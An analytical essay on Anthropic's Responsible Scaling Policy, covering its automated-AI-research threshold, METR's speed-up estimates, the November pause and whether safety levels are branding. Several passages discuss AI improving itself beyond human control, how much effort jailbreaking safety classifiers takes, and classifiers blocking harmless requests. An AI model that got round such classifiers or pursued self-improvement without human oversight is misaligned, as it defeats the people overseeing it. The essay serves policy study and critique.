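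Lawmakers could settle the doubtful cases in advance by forbidding the release of any model unless its developer shows that it is safely below the threshold. In the example, this would ban every model that scores above 45, including many whose real ability is below 60. That may be justified when a mistake could kill thousands of people. Anthropic's 2025 policy used roughly the same approach to determine when a model needed stronger safeguards. People would still disagree about how much evidence is enough, but they would know what happens if the developer fails to provide it.

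### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test of these ideas because it looks like a bright line. It has no numbered level and centers on a simple figure, progress at double the normal rate. It concerns one danger, that AI will help build better AI, which will then speed up the research further until people can no longer keep up.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic said it meant the first.

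Anthropic explained the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computing power it uses and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. Doubling the researchers' output wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on other things, such as the computing power available for experiments.

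Whether Anthropic had already crossed the line by the summer may have depended on which meaning was used. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In all of his economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. If he was right, Anthropic had crossed the line in its second sense but not necessarily in its first. Anthropic had clarified the wording in April, before most of that quarter's code existed, so it can't have been reacting to this result.

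The April version also changed the comparison. The original wording referred to the years 2018 to 2024, which anyone can study. The new wording refers to the rate that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to its research. Nobody can observe that rate, because AI did contribute. Anthropic can also count a doubling that it observes or expects, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

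Models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is easier to picture, but according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic thought its latest model in November was not close to it.

### METR's estimate

METR published its study of the speed-up on November 5. Bot Mutiny reports that some of the study's estimates are above two and others are below it. Most of the estimates come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

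| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Its overall judgment, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same growth under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

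These figures are good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up. They are much too imprecise to show whether it has passed exactly two.

They also compare the present with the past, while the threshold compares it with a world without AI's help. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then progress without AI would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. AI has therefore sped it up by a factor of about 1.6. By this rough calculation, Anthropic had not yet observed the doubling in its definition. But if AI was already speeding up research in 2024 and 2025, the earlier trend is too high a baseline, and the true factor is larger.

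Other causes are plausible too. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. It linked the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but could not determine a precise growth rate.

Informed people drew different conclusions about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had by July 15, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and wrote after reading its November study that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. The researchers' view and Cotra's are about different dates and don't contradict each other. But forming an opinion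 took eleven weeks inside the company, so this is not a line that people can simply see.

### Crossing a line in advance

Anthropic announced the result in documents for its planned stock market listing, and Zinner traces the changes through three versions of them. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of the models it already had.

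In the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company is heading. But someone who asked in mid-November whether Claude had crossed the line could have found an official document to support either answer.

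A good reason to count expectations is that test results always arrive late, since they show how fast research was going when the company built the models. If Anthropic had waited for proof, the acceleration it worried about would already have been under way. The same reasoning led it to activate ASL-3 before it was sure that Claude Opus 4 needed it.

An outsider with access can examine past test scores, but a line based on what the developer expects is much harder for anyone else to check because it depends on a forecast. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

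The consequences of crossing this threshold are not clear-cut either. Anthropic plans several measures at this point, including ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system. The system would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. Some of this work had begun long before November, and Anthropic's commitments to delay development apply only in certain competitive situations.

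The April version of the policy also requires an outside review of a Risk Report if Anthropic has heavily redacted the report and it covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the automated-research threshold. In November the company said that it had met the threshold but did not say that any existing model had. A bright line is supposed to have a fixed consequence, but it is unclear whether the review requirement applied yet.

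### News without a numbered label

The research threshold has no short name like "ASL-3", so journalists had to describe it in their own words. Their articles show what they could convey without a short name.

AP (2026) summarized METR's study by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. This is a fair description, and readers can understand it without knowing anything about Anthropic's policy. But it doesn't mention a threshold, so readers have no reason to think that the number two is especially important.

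News outlets also covered the first hint in Anthropic's filings, on November 2, very differently. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) led with the company's finances and listed "new AI safety text" last in the summary. *Anthropic: May Soon Reach the Threshold for AI Significantly Accelerating R&D* (Yang, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, put the threshold in the headline and correctly added that Anthropic had not found that any current model had crossed it.

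Journalists could misread the threshold even without a number attached to it. In February, Business Today (2026) presented it largely as a warning about jobs, under the subheading "Elite jobs in the crosshairs". Anthropic does write about AI that could replace research teams, but it set the threshold because fast research could threaten international security.

None of these articles confuses a grade for safeguards with a grade for danger, as reporters often did in May 2025. "Twice as fast" is easier to understand than "ASL-3". But the articles share no term that would help a reader recognize that they are about the same threshold.

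The comparison isn't entirely fair to the unlabeled line, because Anthropic publicized the ASL-3 activation much more. It activated ASL-3 at a product launch, with a long report and interviews, but declared the research threshold met in a paragraph of a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A number might have made the event easier to notice, but a press release would have too.

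### The pause in November

On November 30, Anthropic took a step anyone could understand by pausing the general release of new advanced models. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

The pause came 20 days after Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, but the public explanation doesn't establish that meeting the threshold caused the pause. The summary of CNN's report gives the pace of development as the reason and doesn't mention a threshold. Amodei introduces Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps toward the principles he wants in legislation, and as a way to show that the company believes in those principles. He doesn't say there that a safety level or the research threshold required the actions.

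The policy didn't clearly require a pause either. Meeting the research threshold leads to a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic had also said since April that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The threshold may well have influenced the decision, since both concern how fast AI is improving. But a pause in general releases would be an odd response to that threshold alone, because the danger comes from models that do research inside the company, whether or not the public can use them.

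The pause worked better as communication than either the threshold or the levels. Customers and rivals can see, without running any tests, whether a new advanced Claude model goes on general sale. But they can't predict the next pause from this one, as they could if Anthropic had named a limit and said that crossing it would always lead to the same result.

### Where to draw a line and where to use levels

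A bright line works best for an act that leaves a record and that nobody needs to do by degrees. Letting an AI system build its successor without human control may be such an act. Kaplan wrote that AI must not improve itself recursively without human oversight. Yang reports that Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The scientists' 2024 line on self-improvement is similar. An evaluator inside a company could check whether a person had approved each training run, without having to calculate whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1.

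Even this line needs careful wording. An employee could approve a training run without understanding it, and Anthropic told investors that it might lose sight of some processes as Claude did more of the work. Lawmakers would have to specify what the employee must review and be able to explain. Otherwise, a company could have an employee sign off on every run long after people had lost control of the research.

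Levels are better suited to safeguards, because different degrees of protection are useful. A customer or regulator learns more from hearing that a developer can stop criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services than from hearing that its security is "adequate". A developer can also move up a level as a precaution without shutting down its business.

Neither format can make up for missing evidence about what a model can do. In doubtful cases, stating what the company has concluded and why would help more than the choice of format. Anthropic's November filing did this in one respect. It told investors that the company had met the research speed-up threshold based on what it expected, not what it had observed, which is a conclusion short enough to fit in a headline.

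## Are safety levels mostly branding?

Anthropic benefits from looking careful, so it would have a reason to publish safety levels even if they changed nothing about how it builds its models. In November 2026, more than a thousand people signed a statement accusing it of "safety branding".

A label can help a company's reputation and still describe real work. If it were only branding, the company would give up little to use it, make the same decisions without it, and never use it to disclose bad news, such as that a new model might be dangerous. The effect on decisions is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without an RSP, and most of the evidence comes from people who work there.

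### What ASL-3 changed inside Anthropic

In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks in this area without something very much like the RSP.

His account is believable partly because he explains how a document could have had this effect. A few researchers can invent a classifier, but putting it into service takes many teams. Engineers had to build it into Anthropic's systems and keep it cheap to run. Other employees had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own ideas about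 what was dangerous. The RSP made it common knowledge among Anthropic's staff, though not between companies, that the company had publicly adopted this goal and that its leaders supported it.

Karnofsky also says the report that Anthropic published with the activation has had a lasting effect. When employees discuss changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, someone often points out that they will have to explain the change in the next update.

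He has an interest in defending a policy he worked on, but he doesn't defend all of it. He is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved so much effort, and concedes that the researchers might have found more useful work to do.

His verdict on security is more mixed. ASL-3 led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and put a lot of effort into limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. He worries that this focus on preventing the theft of model weights drew effort away from duller, broader improvements.

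Employees also disagreed about what the ASL-3 Security Standard meant. Some thought it had to stop even technically sophisticated colleagues with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover the threat from such people, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that easier standard without the limits on data flow. Eight days before the activation, Anthropic wrote something close to the easier reading into the policy. If he is right, the standard Anthropic finally adopted didn't require the limits on data flow, its most distinctive security measure, although the vaguer earlier version may have prompted the company to build them.

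### What outsiders can confirm

Volunteers and government institutes have tried to bypass the classifiers, so there is good outside evidence that the classifiers exist and take effort to bypass, but outsiders can't confirm why Anthropic built them.

Amodei gave a different reason from Karnofsky's in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic has strong biological safeguards because trials of how much its models help people gave worrying results, and because it has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for biological weapons. The two reasons are compatible, since the RSP was supposed to make the company act on such evidence. But if the evidence alone would have led Anthropic to adopt the safeguards, the label did less than Karnofsky thinks.

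The cost is uncertain too. In February, when Anthropic was arguing that ASL-3 had proved feasible, it called the costs "reasonable". In October, when Amodei was arguing that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, he listed the biological safeguards among measures that were "very costly to us commercially". Both descriptions could be true, but without a published figure nobody can tell how much Anthropic gave up. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, agreed that the measures on Amodei's list had cost the company a lot, though he doesn't have access to its accounts.

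Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, doubts that the safeguards make much difference. He estimated in early 2026 that anyone could jailbreak essentially any model in about ten hours of effort, a minor inconvenience to someone working on a biological weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question and might be wrong.

His estimate concerns jailbreaks for a particular request, but Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly against universal ones. An attacker with 100 questions would need 1,000 hours if each question took another ten hours, but only ten hours if one jailbreak worked for all of them.

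Outside evidence better confirms that rivals have similar protections. Anthropic says that some other companies have adopted classifiers for biological weapons, and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the classifiers on and off, confirm this for OpenAI. The tests don't show that OpenAI copied ASL-3. OpenAI announced its own precautionary safeguards for ChatGPT agent less than two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, so it had probably started work on them before then. Both companies may have been reacting to the same improvement in their models.

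### Can a company commit to something it can rewrite?

Critics objected to the policy's name from the beginning. In 2023 Siméon Campos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, complained that "responsible scaling" assumed companies could responsibly keep building more powerful models. He suggested calling such policies voluntary safety commitments.

Habryka objects even to the word "commitment". He argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. He compares the RSP to a website's privacy policy. Suppose a website assures a worried user that its policy forbids sharing private messages, then a week later changes the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and sends the messages to strangers. The website described its policy accurately, but the user would still feel deceived.

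Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly defended the policy as clear about when Anthropic would pause. He replied that he had been describing what the text required, not promising that it would never change. He added that the plan had always relied on governments turning such policies into law, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

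Karnofsky denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal of such policies. He also denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. But this means he was already arguing for a replacement three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and people who took the activation as a sign that the system was working had no way to know that.

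Taken literally, Habryka's argument would also rule out laws, since a legislature can repeal them. A promise that can be changed may still be worth something if changing it has serious drawbacks or requires other people's consent. Anthropic could change the RSP without any outsider's agreement. The main deterrents were internal effort and public embarrassment, so the RSP is a weak commitment but still has some value.

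Mowshowitz wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic had broken important promises and made it harder for others to trust it. He gave the company credit for admitting this before a dangerous model forced it to, but thinks it should now say it "intends" to do things. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the RSP as a set of rigid commitments, which made it hard to improve. Mowshowitz answered that people's anger at a broken promise was the only thing enforcing the RSP. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because Karnofsky relies on embarrassment to make companies keep their safety goals and so can't easily object when a company that drops one is embarrassed.

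Mowshowitz also said that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong. Anthropic's November pause in general releases is an obvious candidate, but by early December it had lasted only days. It is also narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first and then came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic let people believe that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct them. But they see three things it could have done about a commitment it didn't expect to keep:

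- It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, falling behind its competitors.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding.
- It could have dropped the commitment openly and offered something else, such as Risk Reports.

They prefer the third option, which Anthropic chose, but they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have alarmed people, while a report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release would not get the same reaction.

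They weren't more worried partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The commitment therefore meant more to people who took it at face value than to people who had studied it closely, which makes it a poor public signal.

### Competition as a reason to retreat

Anthropic's main defense of version 3.0 is that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore doubts that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If some companies don't prefer mutual caution to mutual carelessness, a better label or a more credible promise won't persuade them. He also thinks that pausing without convincing evidence of danger would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

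Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so competition alone doesn't explain why the promise made sense then but not in 2026. The change in politics explains more. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic and others introduced these policies when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments put competitiveness and growth first.

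This account of what changed is fair, but it also makes Anthropic more responsible for changing the politics. GovAI argues that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for it. Amodei replies that the company supported SB 53 when doing so was politically risky, and argued for a stronger version than the one California passed. But a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz judged that it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

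Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported such a retreat that July, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic caused it. Companies were already loosening other restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans from 2024. Voluntary limits seem to erode when companies can gain money or influence by loosening them, whatever the limits are called.

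### The incentive not to declare a level

A safety level also gives a company a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous model. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a probability p that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring the higher level would cost C in safeguards and delays. If Anthropic says nothing and people later discover that the model had crossed the threshold, it expects to lose L in reputation and lawsuits. A company that cared only about its own costs would declare the level only when p × L is greater than C.

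Let L be 10. If the next level's safeguards cost 1, the company will declare the level once it is more than 10% sure that the model has reached it. If they cost 8, it will wait until it is more than 80% sure. At 50%, it would declare a level with cheap safeguards as a precaution but stay silent about one with expensive safeguards, on equally good evidence. An outsider could then learn very little from the company's silence about the higher level, even though silence matters most there.

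Even a company that cares about more than its own costs will feel this pull. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would require ASL-4. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

The ASL-3 activation shows that Anthropic could resist the incentive not to declare a higher level when the burden of declaring it was moderate. On the day it launched its best model, it said publicly that it couldn't rule out the model helping people make weapons of mass destruction. A company that used the label only for branding would be unlikely to do that. But Anthropic had already prepared the safeguards and had just narrowed the security standard, so declaring the level was relatively easy.

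The higher levels were a much harder test. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers in that time unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or restricted its models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic also worked toward ASL-4 with less urgency than it had toward ASL-3, because the goals seemed remote. It removed the requirement before it had declared that any model needed ASL-4.

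Anthropic's removal of the levels doesn't by itself show whether the company is honest. A cynic would expect a company to drop its levels once they became too burdensome, but an honest company that realized it wasn't going to keep a promise should also say so early, as Williams and Freund argue.

A better test is Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would deliver more bad news once the consequences became milder. There are some signs that it has. In August 2026 it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, and in November it declared that it had met its research threshold. But in its public August report, Anthropic didn't disclose how close its estimate of the research speed-up was to the threshold.

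Milder consequences may therefore make a company more honest when it declares a level, but they also make each declaration matter less. An outside body with the power to declare a level could avoid this trade-off because it wouldn't have to pay for the safeguards.

### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the listing raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week.

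The statement argues that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic uses safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that AI safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. These groups can't all have the same complaint, since accelerationists are unlikely to want Anthropic to pause more often. The range of signatories shows that distrust of the company is widespread, but it isn't additional evidence that the charges are true.

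The charge about weakened pledges is accurate. Anthropic did remove its unilateral pause commitments in February, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its announcement. But "quietly" is a poor description of that change, which the company explained in a long public post and national newspapers covered. The word better fits some earlier changes, such as when Anthropic removed cyberattacks from the ASL-3 standard in 2024.

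The statement is aimed at Anthropic's reputation as a whole. It doesn't mention the ASLs, which are only one part of that reputation. A company could use its reputation for safety cynically and still have good biology classifiers.

### Who hears about the levels

Anthropic publicized ASL-3 when it launched Claude Opus 4, as it presumably would if the levels were mainly a brand. But the accompanying report also listed weaknesses in the safeguards.

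The safety-level label is less prominent in Anthropic's pitch to investors. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares, mentions a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". It links this commitment to the company's legal status as a public benefit corporation and describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it doesn't use the safety levels as a selling point.

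Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of candor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, it was advertising its caution to shareholders less than the branding charge would suggest.

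The ASL-3 safeguards can be a nuisance for customers. Karnofsky mentions complaints that the classifiers blocked harmless requests, and customers asking for exemptions. Some businesses may still choose Claude because they associate it with safety, but it would be hard to separate the effect of a numbered level from the rest of Anthropic's reputation.

The policy probably improved Anthropic's image most among people who worry about AI risk, including potential employees. Some critics say people chose jobs on the understanding that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky suspects this is partly true, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it.
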